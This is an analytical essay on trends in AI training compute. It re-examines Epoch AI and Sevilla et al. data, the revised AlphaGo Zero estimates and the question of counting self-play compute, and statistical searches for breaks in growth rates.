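In the 2022 dataset, two later versions of DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, used far more compute than any other system up to 2017. Epoch AI has since cut its estimates for both by a factor of more than 400. With the new estimates, neither system set a record, and the jump in late 2015 nearly disappears from the series of record-setting systems.

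### Record-setting systems in the 2022 paper

In an appendix, Sevilla and colleagues fitted trends to record-setting systems only, meaning those that used more training compute than every system before them.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time (95% interval) | R² | Fitted line, start to end (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2009 | 10 | 19.9 months (14.4 to 30.4) | 0.83 | 1 × 10⁵ to 3 × 10¹⁴ |
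| 2009–2016 | 7 | 7.2 months (3.1 to 11.9) | 0.81 | 6 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2016–2022, all records | 7 | 8.5 months (2.3 to 19.3) | 0.66 | 4 × 10²¹ to 1 × 10²⁴ |
| 2016–2022, without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 9 | 7.5 months (upper limit misprinted) | 0.93 | 1 × 10²¹ to 1 × 10²⁴ |

The first two rows show the deep-learning break again. Records sped up about as much as the full sample did, though the date of the break was chosen in advance here too.

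The paper's text and table disagree about the later period, and the mistake is probably in the text. The text gives a doubling time of one year when the series includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, but the table gives 8.5 months. The table's row labels do not seem to be swapped, because the chart of records leaves out both systems and shows 26 points, which matches the total of the 10, 7 and 9 systems in the rows without them. The end points also support the table, since the line climbs 2.4 orders of magnitude in a little under six years, and a one-year doubling time would give only about 1.7.

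The last row also has a misprint, since its interval of 6.1 to 7.1 months excludes the estimate of 7.5 months. The interval for the slope, 0.3 to 0.6 OOM a year, implies a doubling time of roughly 6 to 12 months.

The authors saw a discontinuity around September 2015, and the fitted lines show a large one. The line for 2009–2016 ends at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the next one starts more than a thousand times higher, or about 300 times higher without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. These ratios are probably too large, because the earlier line seems to end before September 2015. It climbs only 1.7 orders of magnitude, which takes about 3.4 years at its growth rate. If it starts with Mikolov's language network in September 2010, it ends in early 2014. Extending it to September 2015 would reduce the gap to about 200-fold with the two Go systems and 50-fold without them, so the jump in the 2022 data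 did not depend on them.

### How one project can shape a series of records

Removing two systems from the later period increased the number of records from seven to nine, because a very large system prevents later ones from setting records. AlphaGo Zero held the record in the 2022 dataset from October 2017 to August 2021, so no other system from those years could enter the series, however quickly other developers were increasing their compute. Without AlphaGo Zero, several smaller systems count as records.

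Small errors in compute estimates can therefore have large effects. In *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, GPT-3 broke AlphaGo Zero's compute record after 31 months. In the 2022 dataset, the estimate for AlphaGo Zero was higher and the record lasted 46 months. The two estimates differ by less than a factor of two, which would hardly matter in a regression on a hundred systems.

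Compute estimates for record-setting systems also tend to be too high. Suppose ten systems used the same compute, and analysts estimated each to within a factor of three, the range Epoch AI gives for its "confident" estimates. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest estimate will be nearly three times too high on average, because picking the maximum favors overestimates. Averaging over many systems reduces such errors.

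Sevilla and colleagues warned that outliers were likely to dominate trends in record-setting models, which reflect expensive efforts to advance the field more than the general growth in compute.

### The objection on LessWrong

A commenter on the paper's LessWrong announcement argued that the AlphaGo systems had a huge influence on the large-scale trend. In the authors' spreadsheet, AlphaGo Master used 22 times as much compute as any earlier system, and AlphaGo Zero used twice as much as Master later in 2017. Other systems did not catch up until late 2021. By then, five language systems had passed AlphaGo Zero, and the largest, Megatron-Turing NLG, used four times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

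The commenter also pointed out that the two Go systems' effect on the slope depends on when the analyst fits the trend. In 2018 they were near the end of the data and made growth look steeper, but by 2022 they were in the first half of the large-scale period and made it look shallower. The commenter concluded that the two systems were off-trend even among large-scale systems, because DeepMind had been unusually willing to use so much compute on them.

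Sevilla replied that he was sympathetic to this view. He wrote that including the two systems did not change the median slope but made the results much noisier. This pattern is clearer in the regressions on records. Leaving out the two systems raises the slope only from about 0.42 to 0.48 OOM a year, but it lowers the upper limit of the slope's interval from 1.6 to 0.6 and raises R² from 0.66 to 0.93. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis fit its trends both with and without the AlphaGo systems.

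The reply answers the worry about the growth rate. It also includes the concession that the two most prominent systems in the large-scale group did not follow the group's trend, which makes the group look less like a single kind of project.

### The revised estimates

The 2022 dataset lists AlphaGo Zero at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and AlphaGo Master at about half that. OpenAI's 2018 estimate of a 300,000-fold rise from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero implies a similar figure for AlphaGo Zero, about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

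Epoch AI's current table of notable systems lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP and AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10²⁰. Both are now below AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, at 1.9 × 10²¹, and further below Google's Neural Machine Translation system (GNMT), at 6.6 × 10²¹. AlphaGo Master is also slightly below AlphaGo Fan, at 3.8 × 10²⁰.

Epoch AI's general documentation does not explain the change. The *Changelog* entries for 2024 and 2025 mention updates to the section on estimating compute, but not AlphaGo or self-play. The rules for estimating compute do not seem to have changed either. The database's current field descriptions allow Epoch AI to calculate compute from GPU-hours or from "backpropagation gradient updates", the steps in which a network adjusts its weights, and the *Epoch Database Guide* already had the same wording in early 2024. Each database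 entry has a notes field for the reasoning behind its estimate, so a specific explanation may be there.

For a system that learns from self-play, counting GPU-hours and counting gradient updates can give very different estimates of training compute, because GPU-hours can include the time spent playing games, which gradient updates leave out.

### Self-play and the factor of 400

A rough calculation suggests that the old figure for AlphaGo Zero included self-play and the new one does not. Before each move, the program explored continuations and used its network to evaluate them. Pascutto (2017), in *Zero performance*, took DeepMind's 1,600 simulations per move to mean 1,600 network evaluations, each requiring a forward pass. Training on the resulting position takes about as much compute as three forward passes. If the network trained on each position once, self-play would therefore take 1,600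 ÷ 3, or about 530, times as much compute as training. The revision lowered AlphaGo Zero's estimate by a similar factor, about 460, and AlphaGo Master's by about 440.

The absolute numbers match too. The largest version of AlphaGo Zero had 40 blocks of two main layers each. An analysis on the website Modern Descartes, *AlphaGo Zero*, describes the size of these layers. Each produces 256 values for every point on the 19 × 19 board, and each value depends on a 3 × 3 patch of the previous layer's 256 values. A forward pass through all 80 layers therefore takes:

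80 × 2 × 19² × 256² × 3² ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

This version played 29 million games against itself. With 250 moves per game, the figure used in the same analysis, that makes 7.25 billion positions:

- self-play: 7.25 × 10⁹ positions × 1,600 × 3.4 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 4 × 10²³ FLOP
- training, once per position: 7.25 × 10⁹ positions × 3 × 3.4 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The first result is close to the old estimate and the second to the new one. The calculation ignores the smaller parts of the network and assumes the network trained on each position once, but neither simplification could explain a several-hundredfold difference.

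The revised figure also follows from counting operations, Epoch AI's preferred method. The standard formula, when applied to AlphaGo Zero, leaves out the compute used to produce the training examples. DataHub's *API Access* lists a separate field, in DataHub's copy of the database, for compute used to generate synthetic training data. Self-play compute would naturally belong there, though the field's description does not mention self-play.

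### Whether self-play should count

The argument for leaving self-play out of AlphaGo Zero's compute total is that it makes systems easier to compare. Self-play produces AlphaGo Zero's training data, and AlexNet's total does not include the work of taking and labelling its 1.2 million photographs. Counting only the gradient updates therefore gives a similar quantity for both systems.

But AlphaGo Zero could not have learned without those games, and DeepMind had to run them on real hardware. The Modern Descartes analysis estimates that a shorter, three-day version needed about 2,000 of Google's TPU chips for self-play alone. It multiplies five million games by 250 moves and 0.4 seconds per move to get about 6,000 days of computing, which 2,000 chips could finish in three days. The revised estimate therefore does not show that AlphaGo Zero was cheap, and self-play should count in any test of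 whether companies began paying for flagship projects.

Counting compute by a consistent rule matters more than which rule is used, and the current table may not do this. AlphaStar also learned by playing games, but its total of 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP is of the same order as Lyzhov's estimates from its hardware. NASv3's figure of 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP is far too high for training a single small image network, so it presumably covers the whole architecture search. If the table includes the compute used to search for a network, there is no clear reason to exclude the compute used to play the games. The same inconsistency might explain why AlphaGo Master, a later and stronger program, appears to have used less compute than AlphaGo Fan.

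### A record before AlphaGo

In the revised table, SNM-skip, the language system from December 2014, used about 80% as much compute as AlphaGo Fan, a difference well within the usual error of such estimates. The 2022 paper's line for earlier records ended at a hundredth of SNM-skip's compute, which suggests that its dataset either omitted SNM-skip or gave it a much lower estimate.

SNM-skip used about 500 times as much compute as the 2010–2016 trend predicts for its date, compared with less than 200 times for AlphaGo Fan.

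The next table lists the records in Epoch AI's data from late 2014 to 2018.

| Record-setting system | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Ratio to previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq LSTM (translation) | September 2014 | 5.6 × 10¹⁹ | 4.7× |
| SNM-skip | December 2014 | 3.0 × 10²⁰ | 5.4× |
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.3× |
| AlphaGo Lee | January 2016 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 5.0× |
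| GNMT | September 2016 | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 3.5× |
| ResNeXt-101 (image recognition) | May 2018 | 8.7 × 10²¹ | 1.3× |

AlphaGo Fan barely broke the record for training compute. The record rose much more in the second half of 2014, growing almost 90-fold in less than six months from 3.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in June. An analyst looking for a sudden jump in these data would be more likely to put it in 2014 than in late 2015.

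A rough way to compare the trends before and after AlphaGo Fan is to fit a separate line to each set of records, a calculation Epoch AI does not publish. The version here starts with Mikolov's network in September 2010, because the first few entries in the table are records only because nothing precedes them. It treats versions released on the same day as one system. The doubling time is 4.8 months for the eight records up to SNM-skip and 7.3 months for the ten from AlphaGo Fan to September 2021. The second figure is close to the 7.5 months that Sevilla and colleagues found without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

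At AlphaGo Fan's date, the second line is about four times higher than the first. The gap has a standard error of roughly a factor of 2.7, so a jump of this size could easily be noise. Extended to May 2020, the first line gives about twice the compute that GPT-3 used. A single trend that slowed somewhat after 2016 fits these records about as well as a jump to a new level.

However, without SNM-skip, the gap between the lines grows to about tenfold, which is less likely to be chance. The evidence against a jump therefore has the same weakness as the evidence for one in 2022, because a single entry can change the result.

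### The remaining large-scale systems

Under the new estimates, the Go programs no longer support the earlier finding that training compute for large-scale systems doubled every 3.0 months up to AlphaZero. Their estimated compute falls from 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP for AlphaGo Lee to 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP for AlphaZero, the last of the series.

Lyzhov's stall also appears only if self-play compute is counted. Without it, the record holder at the end of 2017 is GNMT instead of AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3 came 44 months after GNMT and used 47 times as much compute, so compute doubled about every eight months between them.

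AlphaGo Lee, GNMT and NASv3, all from 2016, still look exceptional. They used roughly 200 to 800 times as much compute as the regular-scale trend line gives for their dates. Google built GNMT and NASv3, and its sister company DeepMind built AlphaGo Lee, so the three are better evidence of unusual spending by one corporate group than of a change across the industry. GNMT's figure may also be uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, if it is based on the same guess about the production system that OpenAI made in 2018.

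Epoch AI's table has three systems above 10²¹ FLOP in 2016, none in 2017, one in 2018 and 13 in 2019. In the 2022 dataset, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero filled the 2017 gap. So very large systems appeared every year from 2016 onwards only if self-play counts as training.

The surge in 2019 involved many more developers. Nine of the 13 systems were language systems, including GPT-2 from OpenAI, RoBERTa from Facebook, three versions of Megatron from Nvidia and two of T5 from Google. Their compute estimates do not depend on how one counts self-play, so they are firmer evidence of very large training runs than the Go programs. But the regular-scale line had nearly reached 10²¹ FLOP by late 2019, so a single growing population would also have produced many systems above that level.

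## Searching for breaks in the enlarged database

Sevilla and colleagues fixed their break dates in advance. In 2024, Epoch AI, which maintains the successor to their dataset, searched for breaks among 333 notable systems from 2010 to May 2024. In *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year*, it reported no clear break among notable systems as a whole, but a slowdown around 2018 among the largest. None of the searches put the best break in 2015. The searches could not have dated the deep-learning break, because the data start in 2010.

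### How the search works

Epoch AI compared four curves for the logarithm of training compute:

- a straight line, which means steady exponential growth
- two lines that meet at a kink
- two lines with a jump between them
- a hyperbolic curve, along which growth keeps speeding up without any break

For the kink and the jump, Epoch AI tried many break dates and kept the one with the lowest BIC, the score that Nagy and colleagues had used on hardware records. It ruled out any date that left fewer than ten systems on one side. The standard formula for the score is:

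BIC = k · ln n − 2 · ln L

Here n is the number of systems, k is the number of parameters in the curve, and L is the likelihood, or how probable the data are if the curve is right. If the systems scatter around the curve in a bell shape, this becomes:

BIC = n · ln(E ÷ n) + k · ln n + a constant

E is the total squared error. A closer fit lowers the first term, and each extra parameter adds ln n to the second. With 333 systems, this increase is 5.8 points, so an extra parameter has to cut the squared error by about 1.7% to offset it.

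The second score came from ten-fold cross-validation. Epoch AI divided the systems into ten groups, fitted the curve to nine of them, measured how badly it predicted the tenth, and repeated this until each group had been left out once. It also ran the comparison on 1,000 bootstrap samples. Epoch AI labels the resulting intervals 80% in some places and 90% in others, so their widths are only a rough guide to the uncertainty.

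### Notable systems as a whole

Training compute for all notable systems grew 4.1-fold a year (3.7 to 4.6), close to the 4.4-fold growth reported in the 2022 paper. The next table compares the four curves.

| Curve | BIC compared with straight line | Cross-validation error | Better BIC than straight line | Growth per year after break | Break date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 | 3.27 | – | – | – |
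| Kink | +6.2 | 3.27 | 42% of samples | 5.6× (3.9 to 107,494) | Dec 2018 (Nov 2013 to Oct 2023) |
| Jump | +9.5 | 3.28 | 46% of samples | 4.6× (2.4 to 162 million) | Dec 2018 (Apr 2013 to Oct 2023) |
| Hyperbolic | +2.7 | 3.24 | 24% of samples | – | – |

The kink fits best at December 2018, after which growth speeds up to 5.6-fold a year. But its BIC is 6.2 points worse than the straight line's, it predicts left-out systems no better, and it wins in fewer than half of the bootstrap samples. The interval for its date covers a decade, which is most of the range that the ten-system rule allows. The upper limit on growth in the kink's row is absurdly high because in some samples the break falls near the end of the data, where the second line is fitted to a handful of systems published within a few months.

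The kink's 6.2-point BIC deficit depends partly on how Epoch AI counted parameters. Its table also reports a chi-squared p-value of 0.011 in favour of the kink. That value and the BIC are consistent only if the kink has three more parameters than the straight line, which adds a penalty of 17.4 points, of which the closer fit offsets 11.2. By the usual count, a kink adds only two parameters, a second slope and a date. The deficit would then shrink to 0.4 points, practically a tie. A larger penalty is defensible, because a date chosen from many candidates gives a curve more freedom than an ordinary parameter does. Still, these data do not rule out a kink, and Epoch AI wrote that it could not exclude an acceleration.

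The bootstrap percentages are biased the other way, in favour of breaks, because a flexible curve can bend towards systems that appear more than once in a sample. For the jump, the score from the real data (+9.5) even lies outside the bootstrap interval of −13.1 to +9.0.

### From the Z-score to the ten largest

To study the largest systems, Epoch AI replaced the Z-score rule of 2022 with its top-ten definition of frontier systems.

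Epoch AI said it changed the rule because the new one is less sensitive to outliers and low-compute systems, and because it better matches what Epoch's researchers intuitively regard as the frontier. The first reason is stronger, because adding small systems to the database can change which systems pass the old rule but doesn't change which ten are largest.

The growth rate depends a good deal on the definition. On the new data, the old rule gives 3.7-fold growth a year from 2010 to May 2024 (3.4 to 4.0), and the new one gives 5.3-fold (4.9 to 5.7). The old rule's result is close to the 4.1-fold growth of all notable systems, and the two intervals overlap, as one would expect if the rule divides a single population.

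The choice of ten is arbitrary but has little effect on the result. Epoch AI repeated the analysis for every number from 5 to 20, and estimated growth stayed between 5.15-fold and 5.44-fold a year.

### How a larger database raises the top ten

Selecting the ten largest systems has its own weakness because the result depends on how many systems the database includes. When Epoch AI adds a large system that it had missed, the compute that later systems need to enter the top ten can rise but never fall. If coverage is better for recent years, frontier compute will seem to have grown faster than it did.

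Coverage is much better for recent years. According to the inclusion rules that Epoch AI published in June 2026, the database is most thorough for language and vision systems since 2018, of which it has more than 2,300. For 2010 to 2018 it has fewer than 300. (These counts include systems that do not qualify as notable.)

Epoch AI's table of notable systems shows how much harder it has become to enter the top ten. Counting only systems since 2010, 5 of the 10 from 2013 were among the ten largest when they appeared, compared with 16 of the 62 from 2021. In a bell curve, the top half lies on average 0.80 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 26% lies 1.25 above it. With a scatter of 1.8 OOM, the tighter selection raises the frontier relative to the average system by:

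(1.25 − 0.80) × 1.8 ≈ 0.8 OOM in eight years, or 0.10 OOM a year

The difference between 5.3-fold and 4.1-fold growth is also about 0.10 OOM a year. The calculation is too rough to expect such a close match, since the scatter was narrower in 2013. But it suggests that compute could seem to grow faster for frontier systems than for the rest simply because the top ten are now drawn from more systems.

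Some of the extra competition is real. Many more developers train large systems than in 2013, and the resulting rise in the top ten is not an error. Very large systems attract attention, so the early database probably missed fewer of them than of small ones. An analyst could separate the two effects by drawing the same number of systems from each year and recalculating the top ten, but Epoch AI did not report such a test.

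The first years raise a related problem, because any system makes the top ten while the list has fewer than ten entries. Epoch AI's table has exactly ten systems from 2010 and 2011. Unless older systems held some of the places, all ten count as frontier systems, including a small network that used 1/150 as much compute as the largest of its year. From the end of 2011 to the end of 2013, the compute of the tenth-largest system grew 370-fold, while that of the largest grew only 48-fold. Early growth therefore looks too fast, which would exaggerate any later slowdown. The effect on the whole period seems small, though, because the top 20 grew hardly faster than the top 5, even though a longer list takes longer to fill.

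### The slowdown around 2018

Models with either kind of break outperformed the straight line in every bootstrap sample of frontier systems. Epoch AI ran the search with and without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, for which it still used the old, much higher compute estimates.

| Frontier systems | Break | BIC compared with straight line | Growth per year after break | Break date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
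| With both AlphaGo systems | Kink | −37.9 | 3.3× (2.8 to 4.1) | Jan 2018 (Dec 2016 to Jan 2018) |
| | Jump | −44.2 | 4.4× (3.7 to 5.3) | Jun 2018 (Dec 2016 to Apr 2019) |
| Without them | Kink | −20.9 | 4.2× (3.6 to 4.9) | Jan 2018 (Oct 2016 to Aug 2019) |
| | Jump | −19.2 | 4.8× (3.8 to 6.0) | Aug 2018 (Sep 2014 to Jun 2020) |

Epoch AI left the two AlphaGo systems out of its main result, a slowdown to 4.2-fold growth a year, because simulated games accounted for most of their compute. It contrasted this with 3.3-fold growth when they are included. That is somewhat misleading, because the 3.3 comes from the kink, which scores 6.3 points worse than the jump when the systems are included. The best-scoring curves give 4.4-fold growth with the two systems and 4.2-fold without them. Including them mainly affects the shape of the break, which changes from a kink to a jump, and the strength of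 the evidence.

Removing the two AlphaGo programs also changes the rest of the list of frontier systems. The BIC scores and p-values together imply that the search used about 91 systems with the two programs and about 96 without them, so seven others must have taken their place.

The evidence for a slowdown is very strong by BIC but weaker by cross-validation. Without the AlphaGo systems, the BIC scores imply that the kink cuts the squared error by about 30% on the data used to fit it, but the error on left-out systems falls only from 0.53 to 0.51. This gap is surprisingly large for a curve with so few extra parameters. It may have arisen because each left-out group covered a run of consecutive dates, which would force the curve to extrapolate. For Google DeepMind's systems alone, a break in January 2018 also gave a better BIC score, but Epoch AI kept the straight line because cross-validation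 did not support the break.

A simple forecast supports the slowdown. Using only data up to June 2020, Epoch AI found that the training compute of frontier systems had grown 6.9-fold a year. GPT-3, the largest system of early 2020, used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Extending the trend from there gives 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023 and 3 × 10²⁶ for December 2023. The largest systems of those months, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The old trend's forecasts were three to six times too high. Growth of 4-fold to 5-fold a year gives forecasts within a factor of two of both estimates.

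The date of the slowdown is much less certain than the slowdown. When Epoch AI looked only at the ten largest language systems, the best kink was in June 2020, with an interval from April 2019 to December 2021. Epoch AI suggested that compute for language systems had grown quickly from a low base and slowed once it caught up with the rest of the frontier. It suggested that the frontier as a whole slowed because developers had at first used far less compute than they could have, but by about 10²² FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips to keep scaling. Epoch AI did not have much confidence in this explanation, and the break searches cannot test it.

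### Lohn's search among near-record systems

An earlier report, Lohn's *Scaling AI* (2023) for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also found a slowdown, using a different rule for selecting systems. It included only those that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. (Epoch AI describes them as "within 10%" of the record, which would be a far stricter rule.) Lohn took the data from Epoch AI's database, so the two analyses are not independent.

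For these systems, a kinked line scored 32 BIC points better than a straight one. On the scale in Lohn's notes, a difference below 2 is insignificant and one between 5 and 10 is strong evidence. Lohn also used the Akaike information criterion, a similar score in which the penalty is 2 points per parameter whatever the sample size, and got a one in fifty million chance that the straight line is better. If the kink adds two parameters, the two results together imply a sample of only about 40 systems.

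Such extreme odds hold only if the systems scatter independently around the line. They don't under Lohn's rule, because each record raises the threshold that later systems must meet to enter the sample. The old estimate for AlphaGo Zero was about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so a later system would have needed about 3 × 10²² FLOP to qualify. In Epoch AI's current table, only four systems reached that level between AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 and GPT-3 in May 2020, and none of them did so before October 2019. If Lohn's data included the old estimate, AlphaGo Zero would have kept nearly every other system out of his sample for two years. Epoch AI preferred its top ten for this reason.

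Lohn gave no year for the kink. Epoch AI describes it as occurring after about 2017, while CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* says compute rose steeply through most of the 2010s and more slowly at the start of the 2020s.

Lohn also cited the time between OpenAI's GPT systems as a sign of slowing, since it had doubled from about 250 days to 500 and then again to 1,000. Epoch AI's figures imply that training compute grew roughly 50-fold a year from GPT-2 to GPT-3, then slowed to 4.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which was the usual pace of the field.

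Lohn thought that rising costs and diminishing returns were discouraging developers from building ever larger systems. He also noted that compute might be growing more smoothly across all systems than among the largest, and that only a representative dataset could show this. Epoch AI's results for all notable systems are consistent with this possibility, though its database is not representative either.

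### What the searches mean for late 2015

The best break dates in all these searches fall between January 2018 and June 2020. Three of the four intervals for frontier systems exclude late 2015. The fourth, from the search for a jump with the AlphaGo programs left out, includes it. These results offer little support for the claim that a new trend of very large systems began in late 2015, but the searches were not well suited to test it.

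A single trend line fitted to all notable systems would hardly show the change. In the 2022 data, the large-scale systems made up about a quarter of the total and lay 2.3 OOM above the others. If they had appeared all at once, they would have raised the average by only about 0.5 OOM, which is small compared with the scatter of 1.8 OOM.

The ten largest systems should show the large-scale trend more clearly, but not as a sudden jump. The 2022 dataset had only seven large-scale systems by the end of 2017, so before 2018 ordinary systems would still have taken some of the top ten places. The frontier would have climbed quickly as large-scale systems replaced them, then slowed once all ten were large-scale. A new trend that began in late 2015 could therefore produce a slowdown in about 2018.

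A single population whose largest systems ran into higher costs could do the same. Epoch AI allowed only one break per curve, so its search could not have found both a jump in 2015 and a slowdown in 2018, even if both had happened. Testing the 2022 claim would require a curve with two breaks and enough systems between them to fit a third line.

### Growth rates and inclusion rules since 2024

Epoch AI has since updated the trend for notable systems, using 428 systems from 2010 to September 2025, but did not search again for breaks. It fitted only a straight line this time and referred readers to the 2024 report for the choice of curve. The updated page gives a growth rate of 4.4-fold a year in its headline and 4.7-fold (4.3 to 5.2) in its table of results. The headline figure matches the 2022 estimate and may be left over from an earlier version. The difference is within the margin of error,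 and both rates mean a doubling in a little under six months.

The rise from 4.1 to 4.7 need not mean that growth sped up, because the rules for notable systems changed. In 2022, and still in the 2024 report, more than 1,000 citations could make a system notable. By September 2025, one FAQ answer in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* also listed a training cost of more than $1 million as a criterion, though another answer on the same page left it out. The June 2026 rules require more than 5,000 citations or a cost of at least $1 million in 2023 dollars, with the minimum cost rising to 1% of the cost of the most expensive system to date if that is higher. Epoch AI's *Changelog* for the database does not mention either change.

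A cost criterion selects partly on compute, the quantity whose growth the database is supposed to measure. Hardly any system from the early 2010s cost $1 million to train, so the criterion adds expensive recent systems and almost no early ones. A higher citation threshold similarly skews the recent data towards large systems, because small recent systems have had less time to collect citations. The 2026 rules also favour the version in each family of systems that used the most compute.

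The table of 428 systems shows the pattern that such rules would produce. The 62 systems from 2021 span 7.2 orders of magnitude in training compute, while the 56 from June 2024 onwards span 4.8, and 48 of those used at least 10²⁴ FLOP. Small notable systems are still appearing, but few of them are in the table. Leaving most of them out raises the right-hand end of the trend line and makes it steeper. It is unclear how much of the increase comes from this, because Epoch AI has not published the trend under the old rules.

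The cost criterion matters less for frontier systems, because nearly all of them would qualify without it. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language systems has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. This is the same rate as in the 2024 report for the largest language systems after mid-2020, but the new figure uses the five largest systems instead of ten, and Epoch AI reports no break test for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also gives fivefold growth for the systems that use the most compute, but its chart relies on Epoch AI's data, so it is not independent confirmation.

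Growth estimates are also least certain for the most recent years. The 2024 report estimated that training compute for notable systems grew 4.4-fold a year from February 2022 to May 2024, with an interval from 1.5 to 11.8. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that the figures for the largest recent training runs are mostly informal estimates, since companies often no longer publish them. A slowdown or speed-up since 2022 would have to be very large to show in such data.

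### Searching for the deep-learning break itself

None of this helps to choose between 2010 and 2012 for the deep-learning break, because an analysis that starts in 2010 contains no slow period to compare with the fast one. The ten-system rule would also prevent a search of Epoch AI's current table from considering any break before October 2011, when the tenth system since 2010 appeared.

No published study appears to estimate the date of the break from training compute on both sides of it. The 2024 report noted that growth had clearly changed around 2010, possibly through a smooth acceleration, and left the question for later work.

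Epoch AI's method would carry over easily to data from the 1950s onwards. The result would be imprecise, though, and a rough calculation shows why. Since the slow and fast lines meet at a kink, the error in its date depends on the errors in their heights there:

error in date ≈ √(e₁² + e₂²) ÷ (b₂ − b₁)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the standard errors of the slow and fast lines around 2010, and b₁ and b₂ are their slopes. In the 2022 data, the slow line's error is roughly 0.6 OOM, because it rests on 19 systems. The 333 systems of the 2024 report reduce the fast line's error only to about 0.3 OOM, from 0.4 in 2022. They scatter more widely than the 2022 sample, and most of them date from long after the break. With the 2022 slopes, this gives:

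√(0.6² + 0.3²) ÷ 0.475 ≈ 1.4 years

A 95% interval would then extend almost three years either side of the best date, easily enough to include both 2010 and 2012.

More systems from before 2010 would help most in dating the break, but in June 2026 the database listed only 215 of them, compared with 3,306 later ones. Epoch AI took the older systems mainly from textbooks and reviews, not from a systematic search. A larger sample of them would not reduce the fast line's error of 0.3 OOM, which alone makes the date uncertain by more than seven months.
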